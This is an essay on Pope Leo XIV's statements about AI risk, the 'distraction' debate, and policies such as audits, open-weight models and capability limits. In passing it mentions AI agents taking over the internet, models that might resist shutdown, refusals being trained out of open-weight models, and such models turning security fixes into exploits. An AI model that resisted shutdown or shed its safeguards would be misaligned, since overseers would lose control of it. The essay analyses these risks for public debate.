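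Several large AI companies, including Anthropic, had called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents and take over the entire internet. President Donald Trump called concerns about AI going rogue a "hoax". That month he also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications, because he thought the new name better reflected the technology's potential.

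Leo visited France from 25 to 28 September and talked about AI from the first day. He warned that a "paradise of machines" could undermine humanity, according to PBS News' *Pope opens France trip with warning that a ‘paradise of machines’* (2026). At UNESCO in Paris, he worried that AI might become another "instrument of domination and injustice". Like most of his earlier warnings, these were about human dignity and power.

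On the flight home, a journalist asked Leo whether he worried that AI could pose catastrophic risks or even wipe out humanity, and what the United States and China should do about it. He replied that he was not in "panic mode" and added, "I sleep at night."

Leo then said that the concerns of many AI specialists "should be taken seriously" and that he did not believe they were "fake news" spread for financial or other gain. The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) describes this as an apparent rebuke of Trump, though Leo did not name him. Leo's answer also contradicts the theory that warnings of catastrophe are just advertising.

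Leo was more direct about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI. He had just read that the company's head claimed to have found a way to put guardrails into AI, and he pointed out that the same man opposed limits and government regulation. Leo's complaint is reasonable even if the guardrails work, because a company that builds its own guardrails can also remove them.

He wanted political leaders, AI executives and social organisations to meet and discuss "what is happening already and what could be down the road". He said that ignoring the possibility and saying it would not happen was "probably not the most responsible" approach. He also said the Vatican was promoting dialogue and research to make sure AI did not reach a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation".

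Leo was "relatively optimistic" that this could succeed. According to Kathpress' *Papst wegen KI "nicht in Panik"*, he thought so because enough people cared about the subject for reasons other than power. But he insisted that the work had to continue and that nobody could sit back and pretend nothing would happen.

Leo was calm about the danger while still thinking it real enough to work on. News organisations emphasised different parts of this answer. Someone who saw only Mares's headline might have concluded that he dismissed the danger, while the headline in the Straits Times could suggest that he was alarmed.

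Leo was still much less worried than Coxon. He gave no probability, did not ask any company to stop training more powerful models, and proposed nothing more specific than talks and study. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction is one in ten, a meeting of political and business leaders is a very modest response. But Leo has no particular reason to trust that estimate over a lower one, and he does not need a number to see that the risk deserves attention.

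A safety researcher might take Leo's phrase about removing humanity "from the conversation" to describe a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments delegate so many decisions to AI that people can no longer change course. Leo may have meant only that ordinary people should have a say in how others use AI, as he had argued in the encyclical. He did not elaborate, and his answers to journalists on a plane carry far less authority than an encyclical.

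### The meeting with safety researchers in October 2026

Leo met safety researchers again on 30 October, when he received participants in a dialogue on the future of AI organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark, Russell and members of the Vatican's AI commission took part, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Leo made his remark about valuing reliable systems above very powerful ones at this meeting.

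He thanked the participants for sharing "your concerns, as well as your ideas and proposals for the future" and gave them five points to consider. He said that the future of AI is not predetermined, that machines are tools and not persons, that people must never delegate certain decisions, and that AI must serve the common good. Finally, he said that people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

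Some of this closely resembles the 2025 appeal, which also ruled out legal personhood for AI, and for much the same reason. Leo fears that personhood would leave victims to "confront a faceless entity". If a bank's software wrongly emptied someone's account, for example, the bank could try to blame the software. Leo's position also partly answers Olah's question about the nature of AI models. He is willing to discuss it, but he does not want the discussion to lead to rights for machines.

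Leo also asked for shared standards, independent oversight and ways for people to challenge decisions about AI. An international inspectorate like the one the drafters wanted would fit that description. But he spoke of people's duty to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" the applications of AI, whereas the drafters wanted to prevent some systems from being developed at all. The difference matters if a system could become dangerous in the laboratory, before it had any applications to reject. Silverman and Catholic Culture quote nothing from the address about superintelligence or extinction.

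### Whether Leo changed his position

Leo told the cardinals on 10 May 2025 that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Fortune (2026) overstates this when it reports that he announced within days of his election that he considered AI the biggest challenge facing humanity. Silverman notes that in June 2025 Leo warned that people could misuse AI for selfish gain or to stir up conflict. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV* (2025) reports that a message sent on his behalf to a United Nations summit in July 2025 stressed that developers and users share responsibility for AI. In all these cases the danger came from what people might do with AI.

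The encyclical mostly kept to that approach. By September 2026, however, Leo was saying that AI itself might destroy humanity unless someone prevented it, and that the Vatican was working with others to do so. This appears to be the first time he said so publicly as pope.

His answer may not mean he had changed his mind. A journalist chose the subject, and Leo might have given the same answer a year earlier if asked. The appeal had brought superintelligence to his attention in September 2025, and *Antiqua et Nova* had mentioned existential risk before he was elected. But he had chosen not to raise the subject in his encyclical, so he had at least become more willing to talk about it.

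The flight remarks also count against Häggström's guess that Leo left existential risk out of the encyclical because he thought AI could never threaten humanity. Someone who believed that would have little reason to defend the experts' warnings or to talk about what "could be down the road". Leo may have believed this in May and changed his mind because of the events of the summer, but a simpler explanation is that he always considered the danger possible and thought other subjects mattered more.

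His priorities have changed much less. In November he spoke about work in Buenos Aires, and his diplomats in Geneva focused on autonomous weapons. By early December 2026 he had not published a formal document on losing control of AI or endorsed the conditions for superintelligence that Benanti helped to draft. A few sentences on a plane are weak evidence of a new direction, especially since the Church judges a pope's intention partly by how often he repeats a point.

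### Do AI companies gain moral cover?

An AI company can benefit from appearing beside a pope, even if everyone involved is sincere. Customers may trust it more, talented people may feel better about working there, and politicians may think it needs less regulation.

In February 2020, Microsoft and IBM joined the Pontifical Academy for Life in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which committed them to principles such as transparency and impartiality. The document included no inspections or penalties, so each company could advertise its commitment whether or not it changed any of its products.

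Commentators on the 2026 launch mostly hinted at the charge. *Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah’s remarks at Pope Leo’s event for encyclical* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, says it is unclear why Anthropic was the only AI company with a speaker. The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* describes Olah's suggestion that language models might be more than statistical systems as "true to Anthropic's brand". Such a claim can make a product sound more impressive even if it is sincere.

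A stronger reason for suspicion is that Olah promised nothing. He admitted that commercial pressure affects Anthropic but did not offer to delay a model, let outsiders inspect one or give money to displaced workers. A company loses very little by admitting that it has bad incentives, and the admission may even make it look more honest than its rivals.

Defenders of the invitation thought the Church had to talk to someone who builds the technology. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?* quotes Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a Jesuit university in California, as saying that Olah was "probably the right person" to choose from the industry. National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership* reports that a Vatican official conceded the invitation was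 unusual but saw it as a sign of how seriously Leo takes engaging with the world.

Olah's remarks are a better defence. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* argues that no leader of a major AI company had told so large an audience that the companies should not develop frontier AI on their own. Anyone who wants to regulate Anthropic can now quote one of its founders. The company did not get a flattering encyclical in return either, since Leo criticises private firms for holding most of the power over AI and for choosing the values that chatbots follow.

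Leo's remark about Nvidia suggests that the contacts have not made him reluctant to criticise the industry, but Nvidia's head had not been his guest. Criticising Anthropic by name when he thought it deserved it would be stronger evidence, and he does not appear to have done so yet.

The October meeting is less open to the charge because the Vatican's partner was a campaign group that does not sell AI. But campaigners can also gain from a pope's reputation, and a photograph with Leo might persuade people of a forecast he has never endorsed. The Vatican could reduce both problems by inviting researchers who disagree with its guests and by publishing what each side asked for. Its commission could also publish a critical assessment of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic would have little reason to object, since Olah asked for informed critics who would tell AI companies when they are failing.

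## Do warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Leo told journalists that people should take seriously warnings about AI destroying humanity, a subject that some critics think already gets too much attention. Their "distraction argument" is that such warnings make it easier to ignore people whom AI is hurting now, such as the moderators in Nairobi.

Warnings of catastrophe could compete with present harms for public concern, lawmakers' time and money. A voter can worry about both her job and extinction, but the same hour of a committee's time or dollar of a foundation's money can't go to both. An experiment on voters therefore can't settle whether such warnings draw a parliament's attention from present harms.

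### The argument as critics made it in 2023

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a version of this worry in *Nature* in 2016, before ChatGPT was released. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interview study from 2022, a humanities scholar observed that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom fill their books with "wonderful stories" about superintelligence. The scholar thought these stories made superintelligence easy to talk about but were not evidence that it posed the greatest risk.

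This question became a public dispute in 2023, after leading scientists and executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In June, *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In August, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*, citing wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography.

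Critics who say these warnings distract from present harms point out that politicians learn about AI from a few briefings, hearings and news stories. A claim that everyone might die seems more urgent than a claim about a wrongful arrest, so politicians hear it first. The obvious witnesses on future models are the people building them, so executives testify instead of people whom a program falsely accused of fraud. The companies also benefit, because officials who are writing rules for future models have less time to regulate the ones already on sale. The warnings may also advertise the companies to investors. All of this can happen without anyone lying or intending the result.

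Some critics add that the people who set priorities live far from those who suffer. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy people in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It also notes that a House of Lords committee warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The committee thought catastrophe less likely but did not rule it out.

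### Replies to the critics

*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, appeals to a basic rule of risk management: the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. On this view, the editors had to show that extinction was extremely unlikely before dismissing it, and the certainty of other harms was not enough. This is a good reason to discuss the risk, but the risk could still get too much attention.

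*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into premises and asks whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it leads anyone to neglect present harms. The paper finds a simpler explanation for the investment in AI, which is that ChatGPT made people want to invest and the rush of investment then made others more afraid. It accepts more of the argument about lobbying, since executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well distract from present harms.

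The companies' later behaviour is a problem for the critics' argument. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which was mainly about catastrophic harm. Even if warnings of catastrophe helped these companies avoid regulation, they did not want a legislature to act on those warnings.

A third reply is that present harms and catastrophic risks are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, if fake videos taught people to distrust every official announcement, a government would find it harder to contain a pandemic. Work to counter disinformation would then reduce catastrophic risk too. The paper describes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

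### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the part of the argument that concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

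Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent across the texts, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

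Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on AI's capability of causing each one, its likelihood within ten years, and its impact if it happened. If the distraction argument held for individuals, people who had read about extinction should have given immediate harms lower ratings.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses, which makes flukes more likely. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

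| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability: existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability: immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability: immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability: immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
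| Likelihood: immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood: immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact: immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact: immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 per cent of its range. Most of the estimates for immediate harms also rose, though only the rise in the first study is clearly more than chance. In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

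One result from the second study fits the distraction argument. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten, though the adjusted p-value just missed the usual threshold for significance. The fall did not recur in the larger third study, where the p-value implies that the true effect probably lay between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the two studies is a fall of roughly 0.15 points, which would be too small to matter much even if it were real.

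The title of the article is therefore a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi are more accurate in the text, where they write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further than they do, saying the experiments show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" draw attention from present problems.

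### What ratings cannot show

The main test of the distraction argument used ratings, which don't force people to choose between concerns. Someone can give both job losses and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Participants did rank outcomes in the first two studies, which is closer to a real choice.

The participants also read five short items once and answered straight away. People who had heard about extinction every week for a year might respond differently, perhaps by growing tired of AI altogether. And ratings on a ten-point scale don't measure how editors, senators or popes decide what to work on, because they respond to lobbyists, rivals, staff and the day's events.

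Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments since. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, still calls the question contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. The review concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show whether institutions' agendas, funding and regulation are affected. That seems right, and the critics of 2023 were mostly complaining about institutions.

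### Ten hours of committee time

Suppose a parliamentary committee has ten hours for AI this session and plans to spend seven on present harms and three on catastrophe. A researcher then resigns from an AI company with a public warning, and members ask for two more hours on catastrophe. If the total is fixed, the time for present harms drops from seven hours to five, as the critics fear.

But the warning might also interest members who had never thought about AI, and a papal letter about jobs might interest others. If the chair responds by extending the total to 16 hours and splitting it evenly, catastrophe goes from three hours to eight and present harms go from seven to eight, even though the share for present harms falls from 70 to 50 per cent. With an even split, present harms get more time than before whenever the total exceeds 14 hours.

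So a falling share isn't proof of distraction, which is a problem for studies of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins as evidence that alarmist coverage often has existential themes. But counting such headlines cannot show what editors would have printed instead, or whether they would have covered AI at all. No later media study seems to have answered either question.

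The six extra hours have to be taken from other issues, perhaps housing or disability benefits. That would be a loss under Leo's preferential option for the poor, even if everyone who works on AI were pleased.

Both pictures can be true over different periods. A committee can't add hours to this week, but it can hold more hearings next year if voters demand them. Voters may not be demanding them yet. Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*, reports that American voters were concerned about AI in September 2026 but still ranked economic issues first. AI could therefore still draw attention from other subjects, though its link with jobs may make it hard to separate from the economy.

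### What has happened to lawmakers' time and to money

Britain offers the clearest case of catastrophic risks and present harms competing for one budget and one staff. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks, including the use of AI to help make chemical and biological weapons. The institute therefore dropped bias, a present harm, but it also set up a team on criminal misuse, covering fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms too. Politics may explain the change better than fear of extinction does, since bias had become an unpopular subject with the new administration in Washington.

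The European Union's AI Act fits the view that warnings of catastrophe do not draw attention from present harms. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, at the end of the year in which the warnings were most prominent. The warnings did not produce the Act's rules on software for hiring and credit, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, but negotiators kept those rules while adding duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

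American lawmakers have also kept present harms in view. *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026) reports that the encyclical was coming up in discussions of child safety and labour rules a month after its release. Its evidence comes from Catholic policy experts, who may be inclined to overestimate a pope's influence. In August, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* (McLellan, 2026) reported that the letter was still gaining support. *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (Stanley, 2026) reports that the task force called for these measures in November, two months after a wave of extinction warnings, which evidently had not drawn the bishops' attention away from present harms. None of these reports measures how much time Congress spent on these issues.

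The experts who advise governments do not think mainly about extinction either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of risk most concerned them up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8 per cent of the experts chose them, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6 per cent. A legislator who consulted this panel would hear about both present harms and possible catastrophes.

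There is less evidence on funding. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, including work on democracy and workers' rights. In October 2025 a similar coalition promised $500 million over five years. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, had offered about $40 million for technical safety research. These funders have different interests, and a foundation that supports trade unions would probably never have paid for alignment research. Foundations promised large sums for work on present harms after the warnings, which counts against a simple crowding-out effect, but they might have promised more without the warnings. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether funders moved money from one cause to the other.

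*Magnifica Humanitas* runs to more than 220 paragraphs, so Leo did not leave out loss of control for lack of space. His remarks about extinction in September also did not stop him from speaking about work in Buenos Aires in November.

### Whether a message about work and dignity changes fear of catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help answer the reverse question of whether warnings about present harms draw attention from catastrophe, because one group read only headlines about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. The article does not estimate how those headlines changed fear of extinction, but another researcher could calculate this from the public data. No experiment seems to have tested Leo's message, or any message about AI from a religious leader.

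The nearest test comes from campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. This undermines the distraction argument's assumption that extinction holds people's attention more than present harms do, though it may hold the attention of journalists and prime ministers.

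Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the famous open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Yet about 60 per cent of people say in polls that they are concerned about losing control of AI. Evidently many of them have never looked into the subject.

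Trippenbach and colleagues are worried about extinction. They want campaigners to talk about everyday harms because they think a public roused by those harms would demand rules that also reduce the largest risks. If they are right, Leo's encyclical helps people who fear catastrophe even though it never mentions what they fear. But the message test covers only the first step, rousing the public. Voters angry about jobs might be satisfied with a retraining fund, which would not make anyone safer from a pandemic or a rogue AI system.

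They also explain the weak response to extinction messages partly by a theory that people become defensive when reminded of death. The evidence for that theory is weaker than they suggest, because a large replication project failed to reproduce one of its main findings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a quite different result from a public talk and discussion at Harvard, where the audience's median estimate of existential risk, if AI developed unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Estimates changed most among those who knew least about the subject. That suggests warnings can win over newcomers, as the growing-attention picture requires, though people who choose to attend a talk on extinction are not typical newcomers. The survey did not measure whether they left caring less about jobs.

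The best poll from the days after the encyclical, by The Economist/YouGov (2026), surveyed 1,604 American adults between 29 May and 1 June. Respondents read statements without being told who had made them. Eighty-three per cent agreed with Leo's statement that AI feels no joy or pain and does not know from within what love or work means, and 61 per cent agreed with a second one, which accepted AI so long as people keep their capacity for relationship and love. Only 22 per cent agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, while 50 per cent disagreed.

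This does not show that Leo's worries are almost four times as popular as Yudkowsky's. Leo's first statement describes what AI is and mentions no danger. Yudkowsky's predicts certain death, so someone who put the risk at 20 per cent and was terrified by it should still disagree.

The poll also found that 65 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 71 per cent on a similar question in early May, before the encyclical appeared (YouGov, 2026). These figures give no sign that the letter made people more alarmed about the pace of AI, but two polls three weeks apart can't isolate the effect of one document.

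Pollsters don't seem to have asked how many people have heard of *Magnifica Humanitas*, but it reached beyond churchgoers. Leo's post about it on X had more than 21 million views, according to New Lines Magazine, and WTTW News' *‘Love My Woke Pope’* (2026) describes an Instagram account with over 3 million followers that praised the pope and added "I'm not even Catholic". But a view on X may last only a second, and people can share a joke about disarming AI without reading a text of 200 paragraphs.

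Catholics' views of AI are also poorly documented. ACS Technologies, which sells software to churches, surveyed 1,500 people in March 2026. Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026) reports that Catholics welcomed AI as a tool for ministry but not as a substitute for human connection. Only about 315 respondents (21 per cent) were Catholic, and the company has an interest in churches buying technology. Poplava's *What Catholics Have Told Us About AI*, written for the company, presents the findings as a reason to heed Leo's guidance. The survey took place two months before the encyclical, so it cannot show whether anyone has followed that guidance.

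Leo is at least popular among American Catholics. In a survey taken just after the encyclical appeared, 78 per cent had a favourable view of him, down from 84 per cent the previous summer, according to Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026).

Research on Pope Francis and climate change suggests that this popularity could help or hurt Leo's message. After Francis published *Laudato Si'* in 2015, Jonathon Schuldt and colleagues found that Americans who briefly saw his photograph were more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. But Nan Li and colleagues found that awareness of the encyclical was associated with greater polarisation, and that conservative Catholics who disagreed with Francis on the climate thought him less credible. In the YouGov poll, people who disliked Leo agreed with his statements about as often as people who liked him, but they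 did not know the words were his.

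## Where the two concerns ask for the same policies and where they conflict

Leo's popularity will help people who fear an AI catastrophe only if the laws his readers demand also reduce that danger. Some would, such as a law giving inspectors the right to examine AI companies' systems. Inspectors could check whether the systems are biased against job applicants and whether they can explain how to make a pathogen. But sharing algorithms and data more widely, as Leo wants, could increase the danger.

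### Seven measures

The table compares seven measures that Leo or AI safety researchers favour. Neither side has an agreed programme, so the last column is a judgment.

| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on catastrophic risk | Which concern it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Reveal unfair hiring, credit or welfare software | Reveal models that could help make weapons or resist shutdown | Both |
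| Clear liability | Compensates victims and makes companies more careful | Makes companies more careful, but none could pay for a pandemic | Both, though present harms more |
| Slower deployment | Gives schools, hospitals and workers time to adapt | Small, unless training slows too | Mainly present harms |
| Limits on racing | Ease the pressure to release poor products | Give researchers time to make systems safe | Both |
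| Protection for displaced workers | Preserves incomes, skills and jobs | Almost none directly | Present harms |
| Wider access to models and data | Spreads the gains and weakens monopolies | Puts dangerous abilities in more hands, but makes it harder for one group to dominate | Divides them |
| Local say over AI | Lets a town or school refuse a system | Small, because the most capable models are trained elsewhere | Mainly present harms |

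Audits are the easiest policy to agree on because both sides need the same legal power. An inspector who can run a company's newest model and read its incident reports can share the findings with specialists in discrimination and in biology. The specialists would still compete for salaries, as they did when Britain's institute gave up work on bias. Leo asked for independent oversight in October 2026. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed independent auditors a month earlier. Leo and Altman may mean different things by "independent", since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also replace it.

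Protection for displaced workers could even make a catastrophe harder to prevent, depending on how governments pay for it. If taxes on AI companies' profits gave every adult $1,000 a month, a six-month pause in development that cut those profits by a tenth would cost each adult $600 unless the government made up the difference. In Alaska, where residents have received a yearly dividend from the state's oil wealth since 1982, few politicians campaign for less drilling. Wide ownership, the most useful suggestion in *Rerum Novarum* for a world without wages, would have the same drawback. A government could avoid it by paying a fixed income from general taxes.

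Local control does little to prevent catastrophe because a town's vote against a pathogen or a rogue program would not keep it out. The one way towns can impede training is to refuse permission for a data centre, but the company can usually build in another town. Subsidiarity doesn't require leaving the matter to towns, since it assigns tasks they can't handle to higher authorities.

### Open weights and the universal destination of goods

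In paragraph 67 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo extends the universal destination of goods to algorithms and data. In paragraphs 108 and 109, he opposes letting a few monopolies control them. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe want a few well-guarded organisations to hold the most dangerous models. These positions conflict most clearly over open-weight models.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that engineers adjust in training. A company that keeps them private sells access over the internet and can refuse customers, record what they ask or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can download the model, run it and change it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how quickly models with published weights catch up with private ones.

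Even an open-weight release usually falls short of what Leo describes, because companies rarely share their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best private ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how long ago the best private model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Epoch AI uses a different index of general ability and puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

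The gap is wider for cyberattacks, which matter more here. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months. In the summer, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, had estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. All these comparisons are with proprietary models that companies have already released, so open-weight models are further behind those the companies are still testing.

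Mozilla makes a case for open models that Leo could use almost unchanged. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

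Open weights would also address Leo's warning about dependence on foreign technology, because no supplier could raise the price of a downloaded model or switch it off. The Decoder lists private hosting and protection from a provider's changes among the benefits of open weights, but it also lists what AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

The risk is irreversible because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. Some models barely refuse to begin with. When the safety group SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, the model refused none of the tasks involving cyberattacks or biology with possible military uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

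A test on the Firefox browser shows what an attacker might do with such a model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and argues for open models, sometimes publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

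Dean Ball, who had wanted Leo to say more about machines surpassing people, opposes a world dominated by open-weight models. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, quotes him warning that it could lead to "full AI communism". Ball was by then working for OpenAI, which earns most of its money by selling access to private models. The charge of communism doesn't fit Leo, who accepts private property and denies only that owners may ignore everyone else. It also doesn't fit Moonshot, which had so many customers for Kimi K3 that it stopped taking new ones. Krywko points out that by giving the weights away, Moonshot could spread the model far beyond its own computers.

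People who fear catastrophe have their own reason to oppose monopoly. Kanchwala reports that in September Altman warned about both losing control of powerful systems and concentrating AI in a few hands. If only one government or company had AI that could replace its soldiers, police officers and clerks, it might never lose power, because it would no longer depend on people who could refuse an order. Everyone outside the ruling group would then permanently lose control over the future, which is a catastrophe by the usual definition even if nobody dies.

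A rough calculation shows why someone might want the most dangerous models to have more than one owner, but far fewer than if everyone had them. Suppose each organisation with such a model has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it, or of letting it be stolen by someone who does. With five such organisations, the chance of a catastrophe that year is about 0.5 per cent. With 10,000, it is more than 99.99 per cent. But the danger of domination is greatest when only one organisation has such a model, and a dozen rivals might be enough to remove most of that danger. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out that organisations with good models can also defend themselves and others.

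Leo's principle is compatible with this, because the universal destination of goods concerns who benefits from a good and does not oblige its owner to give copies to strangers. Governments could require companies to share profits, offer cheap supervised access to universities in poor countries, or publish models once equally capable ones had been in use long enough for people to learn what they could do. Most of what Mozilla describes doesn't need a dangerous model. A model small enough to run on a farmer's phone can't plan a pandemic, though that may change because small models keep improving.

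The conflict is sharpest over a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The Church has never argued that the universal destination of goods covers enriched uranium, and it supports strict controls on nuclear material. The same reasoning would justify withholding such a model's weights. Leo does not make this exception in the encyclical, so a legislator could cite paragraph 108 to support releasing a model that Leo might want withheld.

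Restricting open weights would also be difficult. American law can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model's weights, and Mozilla says that the US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If nobody can prevent publication, the months between a private model and its open-weight equivalent are mainly useful for preparing defences. Some defences, such as repairing a browser, can be finished in three months, but others, such as building a vaccine factory, take longer.

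### Agreed limits on capability

In paragraph 106 Leo defends adopting AI more slowly, and in paragraph 107 he asks for political involvement that can slow things down. In November 2026 the companies themselves began to propose limits on AI's development, but not on its adoption.

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a proposal that companies agree on levels of capability and promise not to pass each one until they can monitor their models well enough. He wanted to judge capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, measured after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.

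At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible next word fragment. Its loss is the average, over the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower perplexity is better.

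OpenAI calculates the score on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. Models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5, which often failed at arithmetic, to about 2.1 for models that could do original mathematics.

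Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one such measure. He quotes a member of METR's staff who prefers it to limits on computing power, because much recent progress has come from using computers more efficiently. A company that used the same amount of computation each year could still build better models.

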